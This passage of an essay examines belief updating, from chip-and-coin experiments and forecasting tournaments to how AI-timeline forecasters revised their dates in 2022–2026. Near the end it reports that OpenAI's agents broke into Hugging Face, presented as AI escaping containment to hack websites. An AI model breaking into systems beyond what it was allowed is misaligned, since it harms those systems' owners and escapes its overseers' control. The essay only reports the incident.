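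Suppose somebody's credence that fusion will supply a national grid by 2050 goes as follows.

| Month | Credence | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | | 0.09 |
| February | 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| March | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| April | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The movement is 0.29. Uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.24, so the reduction is −0.15. This person has changed their mind a great deal and is less certain of the answer than when they started.

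A perfectly rational person could have gone from 10% to 40% to 20% to 60%, bad as that looks. By the 1/*x* bound, the rise from 10% to 40% has at most a one-in-four chance. The fall from 40% to 20% is a rise from 60% to 80% in the opposite claim, so it has at most a three-in-four chance. The rise from 20% to 60% has at most a one-in-three chance. Multiplying these gives the whole path a chance of at most one in sixteen. Among a few hundred sensible forecasters, some could easily have a spring like this one.

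A single path must move far more to be convincing evidence of a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for somebody who starts at 50% and updates correctly, a total movement above about 2.07 has less than a 5% chance, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.3. Six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed the higher figure. Too little movement in a single path never proves a mistake. If a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe, and he never commits one, an observer's credence in his victory will creep from 50% to 100% in steps so small that the total movement stays low.

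Averages become informative when there are many paths. Augenblick and Rabin used data from a forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014, in which 3,408 volunteers made 593,218 probability estimates about 291 geopolitical events. On average, movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who showed more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to show more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 for all forecasters and 0.71 for those who made more estimates than average.

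The right-hand side is positive when a credence above 50% is followed by a lower one, or a credence below 50% by a higher one, so this excess means that the volunteers' credences tended to drift back towards 50%. Someone at 80% could have predicted that their later credence would be lower on average, which is the kind of predictable change that is a mistake. Yudkowsky's complaint is about people who take years to arrive at an obvious conclusion, and their credences would move too little. The volunteers' credences moved too much on average, though an average over 291 events could conceal slow revision on some of them.

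Careless reporting might explain part of the excess, since the project paid volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy. If people's stated numbers vary at random around what they believe, the variation adds movement without reducing uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that this variation would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a credence of 50% to explain the whole result, which they consider implausible.

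They also tested two sources of predictions that don't depend on one person's mood. A baseball website's algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, and its estimates moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Betting prices for 286,257 sporting events moved about 5% too much. The volunteers were much further from the rule than the betting market was.

The test misses some errors. It can't detect a bad revision that starts from exactly 50%, because the first factor in the formula is then zero. It also passes people who ignore half the news if they respond properly to the rest. Someone could also revise correctly from a foolish starting credence.

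### Arguments, moods and potatoes

The proof of the expected-evidence rule assumes that a person already sees everything that follows from what they know, which nobody does. Someone who hears for the first time that a reusable booster saves money only if it flies often has learned no new fact about any rocket, but may have good reason to change their forecast. People often change their minds on large questions about technology because of arguments like this.

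*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, extends the rule to learning by thinking. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. One of its theorems, "No Expected Net Update", establishes that the algorithm's present probabilities come to match its estimates of what they will be after more calculation. So the rule doesn't depend on knowing every consequence of one's beliefs in advance. But the theorem applies only in the long run, so it gives little help to a person with a week to think.

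In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and argues that a predictable shift in opinion can be rational. He grants that the standard Bayesian assumptions rule this out, but he rejects those assumptions when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a sensible person can't be sure how to respond to it. Searching an argument for flaws can produce ambiguous evidence. If you find a flaw, you know how to respond, but if you find none, you can't tell whether the argument is sound or you searched badly. On Dorst's account, people who scrutinise different arguments may drift apart predictably even though each step is reasonable. If he is right, a predictable shift is weaker evidence of error when it comes from weighing arguments than from watching rockets.

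Changes of mood are harder to justify. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how the development of AI could go well, and on others the argument for disaster strikes him as oddly specific. The rule against predictable changes of mind allows swings that average out, but not expecting the same swing over and over. If someone follows the rule, their forecast has at most a two-in-three chance of going from 20% to 30%, and then at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times is below half a percent. Someone who knows they will alternate between hope and gloom for the next year is responding to something besides evidence.

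Even modest swings add up under Augenblick and Rabin's measure. If a person's weekly estimate fluctuates around a steady value with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each week adds about 0.005 to the movement. After fifty weeks the total is 0.25, which is all the movement someone starting at 50% should expect by the time they learn the answer. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may give different numbers at different times because they can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once. If so, the average of a person's numbers over several weeks is probably a better estimate of what they think than the number they give on any one day.

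Very small probabilities cause a different problem. In a dialogue Carlsmith invents, somebody demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner objects that this credence has just risen ten-billion-fold, which should have had at most one chance in ten billion of happening. The arithmetic is correct, but the other person gave the first number as a way of saying "no", and never had a considered credence of one in 10⁵⁰ that included expectations about how a few more seconds of thought might change it. Some of the tiny probabilities that people give to new technologies are probably also ways of saying "no", and catching people in a contradiction over them shows mainly that nobody should have taken the numbers literally.

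People can apply this rule too strictly. Suppose a person who once said 0.00002% looks at the evidence again and finds 20% reasonable. By the bound, that change had at most one chance in a million. Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" and move all the way to 20%, rather than settle on a lower number to keep their earlier self from looking foolish. The old number may have been a thoughtless guess, and if so, it should not influence the new one. They should still ask whether they once knew something they have since forgotten.

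The expected-evidence rule relates a person's credence today to the credences they expect to hold tomorrow. They can still decide that last year's credence was a mistake. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and under the rule a change that large should have had less than an even chance. He allows that he may have received enough bad news in between to justify the change, but he is also willing to say that he had been wrong.

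## Do people revise too little or too much after a surprise?

People sometimes revise too little and sometimes too much, and psychologists have documented both mistakes since the 1960s. Differences in the strength of the evidence explain most of the variation between experiments. They explain it less well when the evidence is strong but the change it points to is rare, which is often the case after a technological surprise.

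### Chips and coins

In a kind of experiment made famous by the American psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so drawing four more reds than blues makes the odds about 30 to 1. Edwards called this tendency to revise too little conservatism, and he estimated that people need between two and five observations to change their beliefs as much as they should after one.

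In later experiments, people still usually revised too little, according to a survey of 21 papers cited in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024). But when people in those experiments saw a single draw, the more common colour always made up at least 60% of the bag, so researchers had hardly tested weak evidence. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, point out that in Edwards's own data from 1968, people revised too much when the bags were split 55 to 45.

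By the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that researchers, even those with statistical training, made a different error, drawing bold conclusions from very small samples. In a 1992 paper, Dale Griffin and Tversky traced both errors to one habit. They distinguished the strength of evidence, or how striking it is, from its weight, or how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation is strong, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate.

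*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes a test of the idea on 16 Stanford students. The students imagined a coin that lands on one side three times in five when spun, but they were not told which side. They saw the results of between 3 and 33 spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads.

| Result | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 77% | 85% |
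| 10 heads in 17 spins | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |

Only the surplus of heads over tails matters, since each extra head multiplies the odds by 1.5. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both leave a surplus of three, so they are equally good evidence. The students responded to the proportion of heads and almost ignored the number of spins. In a statistical fit to their answers, the proportion counted nearly six times as much as the number of spins, when the two should have counted equally.

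Edwards had given people fairly large samples with a moderate majority, and with such samples this habit produces too little revision. A rocket that works on its first flight resembles three heads in three spins. A slow decline in launch costs over thousands of flights is more like nineteen heads in thirty-three spins, and people who think like the students would learn too little from it. There were only sixteen students, but Augenblick and colleagues found something similar with hundreds of people, who reacted less to several cards than to one card with the same total evidence.

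In another of these experiments, 50 students considered an imaginary coin that could be either of two types. The first type lands heads 60% of the time and the second 25%. After seven heads in twelve spins, the chance that the coin is the first type is 95%, but the median answer was 65%. When the second type instead landed heads 50% of the time, the correct answer fell to 54% and the median answer was 55%. The median answer therefore differed by only 10 points between evidence that was close to conclusive and evidence that was close to worthless. The students seem to have considered how well seven heads fitted the first type, but not how well it fitted the second.

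### Signs of a new regime

Judging whether a regime has changed is harder, because the right answer may change partway through. Companies have revised both too much and too little. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor makers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method, took this for a fundamental shift and committed significant resources to following them. The shift never came. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. It lost its dominance of the American market and later went bankrupt. Massey and Wu, who recount both cases, ran three experiments to find out when people make each error.

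In the first, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time. It drew from a mostly red urn at first, but before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew this chance, which ranged from 2% to 20% in different rounds. They also knew the percentages of red balls in the two urns, which ranged from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%. After each ball they gave the probability that the switch had happened.

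When switches were common and the urns very different, a blue ball should typically have raised the probability that a switch had happened by 23 percentage points, but people raised it by 12. When switches were rare and the urns similar, it should have risen by about 6 points, and people raised it by 2. Massey and Wu expected the shortfall to shrink in this way, but these averages alone are weak support because the second shortfall was slightly larger in proportion. A model fitted to all the answers is more persuasive. It suggests that people treated the background chance of a switch as 1.7 times its real size when switches were rarest, and as half its real size when they were most common.

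The choice experiment gives the clearest result. Fifty students guessed the colour of each next ball and earned nine cents for every correct guess. They should have started guessing blue once a switch was more likely than not. With rare switches and similar urns, the true probability of a switch averaged only 11% when they first guessed blue. With common switches and very different urns, it averaged 90%.

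Carelessness could produce part of this pattern, because someone who should answer 99% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 other students sequences of balls chosen so that the right answer was about the same in every setting. The students still tended to overshoot in stable, noisy settings and undershoot in unstable, clear ones. The pattern held in 23 of 27 comparisons between settings.

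People in these experiments paid attention to the ball but too little to the urn it came from. They adjusted to their surroundings, as the players who moved a shield to catch cannonballs did, but not enough. Schwinn and Xerox may have made the same mistake in different markets, although two anecdotes can't establish that.

### Knowing the direction but not the distance

An account by Augenblick and colleagues may explain much of why people revise too much after some news and too little after other news. People usually know which way news should move their beliefs, but have only a rough idea how strong it is. Because they know their estimate is rough, they pull it towards the strength they would expect of typical news. They therefore revise too much after weak news and too little after strong news. Someone who had no idea how strong the news was would revise by the same amount every time.

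They tested the account on 500 people recruited online. Each person saw one card from one of two decks, which contained different proportions of spades and diamonds, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The answers fit a simple curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The curve matches the correct answer at a ratio of about 1.8. People gave too much weight to cards below that ratio and too little to cards above it. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were. By this formula, a person treats a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16, 5 as about 3.5, and 20 as about 7.6.

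With a likelihood ratio of 5, the first booster catch should have raised the observer's credence in a fast regime from 10% to 36%. Someone who revised as the card players did would have stopped at 28%, and would have forecast a 15% chance of people reaching Mars by 2040 instead of 17.5%. These errors are small compared with the disagreement over what the likelihood ratio was.

Card decks resemble a mathematics test, so the researchers also recruited 500 basketball fans and described scenes from an invented game to them. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence of who will win than the same basket early on. According to a calculator built on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds. They were less sensitive to the strength of evidence than the card players, even though they knew the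 sport. Familiarity with a subject may therefore not be enough to correct this insensitivity, though card players with more practice at the task did show less of it.

The same pattern appears where people risk real money. Augenblick and colleagues examined more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events and about twenty years of prices for options on the American stock market. Nobody can observe how strong each day's news was, so they compared how much the implied probabilities moved with how much uncertainty fell, as Augenblick and Rabin had done. Far from the deadline, when a day's news usually reveals little about the outcome, prices moved too much. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved by the right amount or too little. This evidence is less direct than the experiments, because time to the deadline is only a proxy for the strength of the news, and option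 prices also reflect investors' attitudes to risk.

The account applies only when people notice the news and know whether it should raise or lower their forecast, and often they don't. When a Starship explodes, one viewer thinks the programme is failing and another thinks it is learning quickly. Someone who can't decide between those readings will stay close to their existing forecast, however informative the explosion was.

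It also suggests that people could revise too little and too much after the same event. After the booster catch, a viewer might stay too doubtful about the next catch, where the evidence was strong, while becoming too excited about Martian cities, where it was weak.

### Small steps in tournaments

Forecasting tournaments show how people revise their beliefs over months instead of minutes. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 predictions that volunteers made on almost 500 geopolitical questions over four years. The predictions came from the same forecasting project that supplied Augenblick and Rabin's data. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Less accurate forecasters tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

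Revising in small steps does not necessarily make a forecaster accurate. Forecasters who did so were more accurate largely because their initial forecasts were better, and someone who starts near the right answer needs to revise less. The questions also favoured small revisions. For example, whether a government will fall by June usually depends on a stream of minor news and on how much time is left, so the correct revision on most days is small.

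The same habit can work less well for forecasts about technology. For the observer who doubted that a tower could catch a booster at all, the first success should have raised her forecast for the next attempt from 14% to 70%. If she never moved more than five points at a time, she would need twelve revisions to get there. Her first new forecast, 19%, would add about 0.26 to her expected Brier score on that question, which is worse than the penalty for answering 50% to everything. Yet if only one question in a hundred called for such a jump, the mistake would add just 0.0026 to her average. She could therefore rank near the top of a tournament even though she handles breakthroughs badly.

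Percentage points can also make a large revision look small. Going from 0.5% to 2% adds only 1.5 points, but it quadruples the credence and may be the right response to strong evidence. The useful part of the tournament habit is probably the frequent checking, while the size of each revision should depend on the news.

### How surprises disappear

A surprise can correct a person's model only if the person remembers having been surprised. In 1972, before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of outcomes such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an outcome had occurred, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had, a pattern psychologists call hindsight bias.

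In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. About 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more foreseeable than one who doesn't. The effect is moderate, but it can hide much of what a forecaster should learn from a surprise. Suppose a forecaster's model gave an event a 14% chance and a rival's model gave it 70%. If the event happens, it is evidence for the rival's model by a ratio of 5. If the forecaster later remembers having said 40%, the ratio appears to be only 1.75. The fusion team avoided this problem by showing its graphs to the laboratory's leadership before the shot.

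Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky found in 1997 that a very surprising outcome can reverse hindsight bias, so that people say they could never have seen it coming. They remember being surprised, but they may still learn nothing if they conclude that nobody could have known.

Experts have further ways to protect a forecast. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes collecting political predictions from specialists and going back to them once the outcomes were known. Some had expected the Communist Party to stay in power in the Soviet Union. When it lost power, they argued that they had almost been right, because the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said their predictions were merely early, or that politics is too chaotic for one outcome to prove anything.

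A narrow outcome can be a good reason to revise a forecast less. Quebec voted to stay in Canada in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%, so a person who had given secession a 50% chance had little to apologise for. The engineers who knew that SpaceX's booster had come within a second of aborting its catch were also right to treat the success as weaker evidence. But forecasters who discount their narrow failures should discount their narrow successes equally, and Tetlock's experts were much more willing to say that they had been almost right than that they had been almost wrong.

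Tetlock asked some experts in advance how likely each outcome was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. He could then use their answers and Bayes' rule to calculate how much they should revise their beliefs after the outcome. Experts whose predictions failed revised by less than this amount, especially those who explained the world through one big idea.

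### A strong sign of a rare change

After a strong signal that a technology has entered a new regime, people will revise their forecasts too little if they underweight the evidence, and too much if they forget how rarely regimes change. The experiments have produced conflicting results about which error is larger.

In another coin experiment that Tversky describes, 40 students knew the probability that a coin favoured heads before they saw any spins. When that probability was 10% and nine of ten spins came up heads, the correct answer was 74%, but the median answer was 85%. After five heads in ten, which is no evidence either way, the median was 22.5%, when the answer should have stayed at 10%. On average, the students weighted the starting probability less than half as heavily as the spins.

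Suppose someone has a 10% credence in a fast regime, then sees an event that is 20 times as probable in that regime as in a slow one. Their credence should rise to 69%. The curve from the card experiment predicts that it would rise too little, to 46%, while a formula fitted to the coin students' answers predicts that it would rise too much, to 84%.

The card result probably deserves more trust. When Augenblick and colleagues repeated their experiment on another 500 people, with starting probabilities of one in two, one in three or one in four, people took those probabilities almost fully into account. People who have a definite starting credence and see a clear event are therefore more likely to revise too little. But the lowest of these probabilities was one in four, while a technological upheaval may start from one in a hundred or less. Many people also have no starting number in mind when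 they hear of a breakthrough, and they may behave more like the students in the coin study.

Whether people revise too little or too much may depend as much on how the question is asked as on the evidence. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave people the same information and found that they revised too little when judging the underlying state but too much when forecasting outcomes. If that carries over to technology, people who have just watched a successful launch may revise too little their belief about whether progress has sped up, but raise their forecast of next year's launches too much. The model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts overreaction when a situation is complex and its signals are noisy. Most technologies are more complex and give noisier signals than the urns used in laboratory experiments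 on belief updating.

Participants in these experiments usually knew how the process worked, saw dozens of examples and often learned the answer within minutes, yet practice helped only somewhat. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, nearly all the improvement came in the first quarter of the session. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) compared 12 settings and found clear improvement in some and almost none in others. The difference depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Someone following Starship sees only a handful of flights a year, and the feedback may be inconsistent because a good flight can come just before three failures.

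Laboratory participants also have no stake in which urn the computer is using. Massey and Wu suggest that a shopkeeper with a stake in the old way of trading may be slower to notice a change than an online rival who profits from it, though they did not test this. The petrol-station owner has a similar stake. Her income depends on petrol cars and she has a twenty-year loan to repay, so she has reason to dismiss each sign of electric cars as a fad.

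One person can use Tetlock's method outside the laboratory, on a single event. Before a flight, the forecaster writes down a credence in the fast regime and the chance of success in each regime. Someone who had a 10% credence in the fast regime before the booster catch, and put the chance of success at 50% in that regime and 10% in the other, would be committed to a 36% credence after the catch succeeded. If their credence was instead 15% or 80%, they would have to say which of the three numbers they no longer believed, or what else they had learned from the flight.

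## How have observers of AI revised their forecasts since 2022?

Forecasters have often had to revise their predictions about AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind both programs, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long doubted that such machines would come soon. He said that summer that it was traumatic to have his core beliefs collapse.

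Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had been familiar for years with the argument that people might lose control of advanced AI. He wrote in August 2023 that he had resisted it emotionally, partly because researchers want to feel that their work does good. His earlier attitude resembles Newman's notional assent, whereas Hinton was describing a forecast that had failed. But all three were recalling what they used to think, and people misremember their old forecasts.

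### Numbers on record

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on several standard tests. The forecasters expected the best program to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

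That result surprised both groups, but the specialists had given it roughly four times the probability that the other group had. Anyone who had trusted the two groups equally should therefore have come to favour the specialists by about 4 to 1 on questions like this.

By 2025, forecasters could no longer rely on always guessing higher. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a survey whose respondents expected AI to reach 88% on a benchmark of real programming problems by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The same respondents expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

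### A jump that did not come

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, revised his forecast because a surprise he had thought plausible, very fast progress in 2025, did not happen. At the start of that year he gave a 25% chance that by the start of 2029 AI could do all the research and engineering needed to build better AI. He thought such fast progress was plausible because companies were greatly expanding training in which a model practises on problems that a computer can check.

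Greenblatt's main gauge was the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a human professional would need. He had thought the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it fell well short, and GPT-5, released that month, was not a large improvement. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his 25% estimate to 15%, and his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

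Progress sped up in 2025. The time horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. The forecaster still lowered his probability of full automation by 2029, because he had given weight to an even faster jump that did not happen. The size of his revision implies that a year without such a jump was a little over half as likely if full automation would arrive by 2029 as if it would not. He lowered his probability for 2033 by less, because one year without a jump leaves most paths to full automation by then open.

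A reader asked whether Greenblatt was giving too much weight to one model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. In that case, a modest release was likely even if AI was progressing quickly. Greenblatt also relied on other results from that year, which partly answers the objection.

Within months many programmers had the opposite experience. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known programmers, called AI agents "slop" and said they needed another decade. In December he tried new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, recounts the episode. Wiblin had been finishing a video about why forecasts of AGI were moving later when opinion reversed.

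An index that combines 40 benchmarks showed no sudden break that winter, though since September 2024 it had been rising two to three times as fast as before. Wiblin explains the shock by saying that agents had become reliable enough at each step to finish a long job. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The shock came from a smooth trend crossing a threshold, as it did when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

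Wiblin then sorted the evidence of 2026 by whether he had expected it. Useful agents had come about a year early, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he thought possible, so he shortened his forecast on both counts. The time horizon was doubling every four months, as he had expected, so it did not change his forecast. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm had ordered 120 eggs with no means of cooking them and had run its bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, which he counted as evidence for a longer forecast. Overall he brought his forecast forward by about a year.

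The leading AI companies' combined revenue may be growing faster only because the faster-growing companies now make up more of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that this combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic, its smaller rival, tenfold. If one firm starts at $100 million and triples every year, while another starts at $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although neither firm's growth rate has changed.

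### A scenario with dates on it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has kept the most detailed record of its revisions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at everything, by the end of the year.

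In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. Counting each prediction equally, instead of grouping them by type, gave 75%. At 65%, the progress the scenario predicted by the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months. That would delay AI's takeover of coding to the end of 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029.

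The group also forecasts separate milestones, which are easy to confuse. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder to build. A company would choose it without any human researchers over the best human researchers in the world without AI. The table gives the date by which each forecaster thought the milestone was as likely as not to have been reached, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

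| Milestone | Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| Automated coder | Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | – | – | End of 2028 | During 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland, Halstead | – | – | – | During 2027 |

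In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to new measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

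Until August the group based these dates on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two methods it then added. One used AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group preferred, used how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His overall forecast, which gave weight to all three methods, was half a year earlier. The group now judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

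In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland's change was the most striking. In August he had put the chance of an automated coder before 2030 at no more than 50%, but by November he expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

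All three changes in the table are in the same direction, but that is too few changes to show the predictable drift that the expected-evidence rule forbids. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, and during 2025 the group had moved its dates later.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main cause of the November revision was a report by METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one score, and since October 2025 its models' scores had risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15.

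Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

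Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to messier work.

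The AI Futures Project used METR's numbers to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The calculation takes roughly 80% of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and adds it to 1. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. But the estimate depends on which of METR's numbers are used. The 1.4 for all developers gives a speed-up of 1.3, which would have been much less surprising, and METR's widest range gives anything from 1.1 to 2.5.

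The group then discarded every simulated future that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up. In half of those that remained, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule to a simulation, but the forecast then depends on the few runs that were least likely under the model. The model had put the probability of the observation below 4%, which may mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them also used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

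Kokotajlo shared the forecast and commented that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The idea was not new to him, since he had already given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. But his forecast had just moved by at least a year, and that alone could explain strong feelings.

### Late repairs and overreactions

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that many people who changed their minds that month had learned little from METR and were making a revision they should have made earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing figures on their own acceleration for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

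How much the report should have changed readers' forecasts depends on how far they already believed Anthropic's account of its progress. If a reader had given that account 60% credence, even complete confirmation could only raise it to 100%, so any forecast based on it should have shifted moderately. A reader whose forecast was transformed must have given the account very little credence. That may have been reasonable, since a company has an interest in seeming ahead of its rivals, and an independent check is stronger evidence than another press release. Mowshowitz's criticism applies to people who had no such reason for doubt and had not thought about the figures.

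He also worried that some people were now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if there were still none at the end of 2028.

The same person can make both mistakes. Someone who ignores a year of moderate evidence and then reacts to one vivid report will revise too slowly before the report and may revise too fast after it. The less accurate volunteers in forecasting tournaments behaved much like this. Revising late is still better than not revising at all, but someone making up for a year of inattention has no recent forecast to start from and can easily count the old evidence twice, once by itself and again as part of the new report.

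### News from 2026, read in 2006

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different check in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that twenty years earlier, he and his colleagues dismissed the idea of a singularity, a runaway advance of AI that transforms the world. They said that if it were coming, there would be warning signs, and that the time to panic would be when those appeared. Their examples included AI agents escaping their containment to hack websites, and AI solving the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics with a million-dollar prize for each.

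In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, an OpenAI model built on an approach by human mathematicians to solve the Millennium Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. It proved that an initially smooth flow, under a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. Aaronson asks whether he would have called this news the start of a technological singularity if he had heard it twenty years earlier, and answers "yes, absolutely". He accuses sceptics of playing a "shell game", in which they accept each achievement once it has happened, deny that they ever doubted it, and name a new one that would change their minds.

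The test is useful for the same reason as writing down likelihoods before a rocket flight. Suppose a sceptic in 2006 thought there was a 1% chance that a singularity would be starting by now, and would have agreed that such news was 100 times as likely if one was starting as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should now be about 50%, and if it is still 1%, they should explain why.

In 1979 Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess. If Hofstadter had received news of its victory in 1979, he might well have drawn the wrong conclusion, because he didn't know that skill at chess could be separated from other abilities. A person in 2026 may similarly have learned that an AI can solve a Millennium Problem and still run a café badly.

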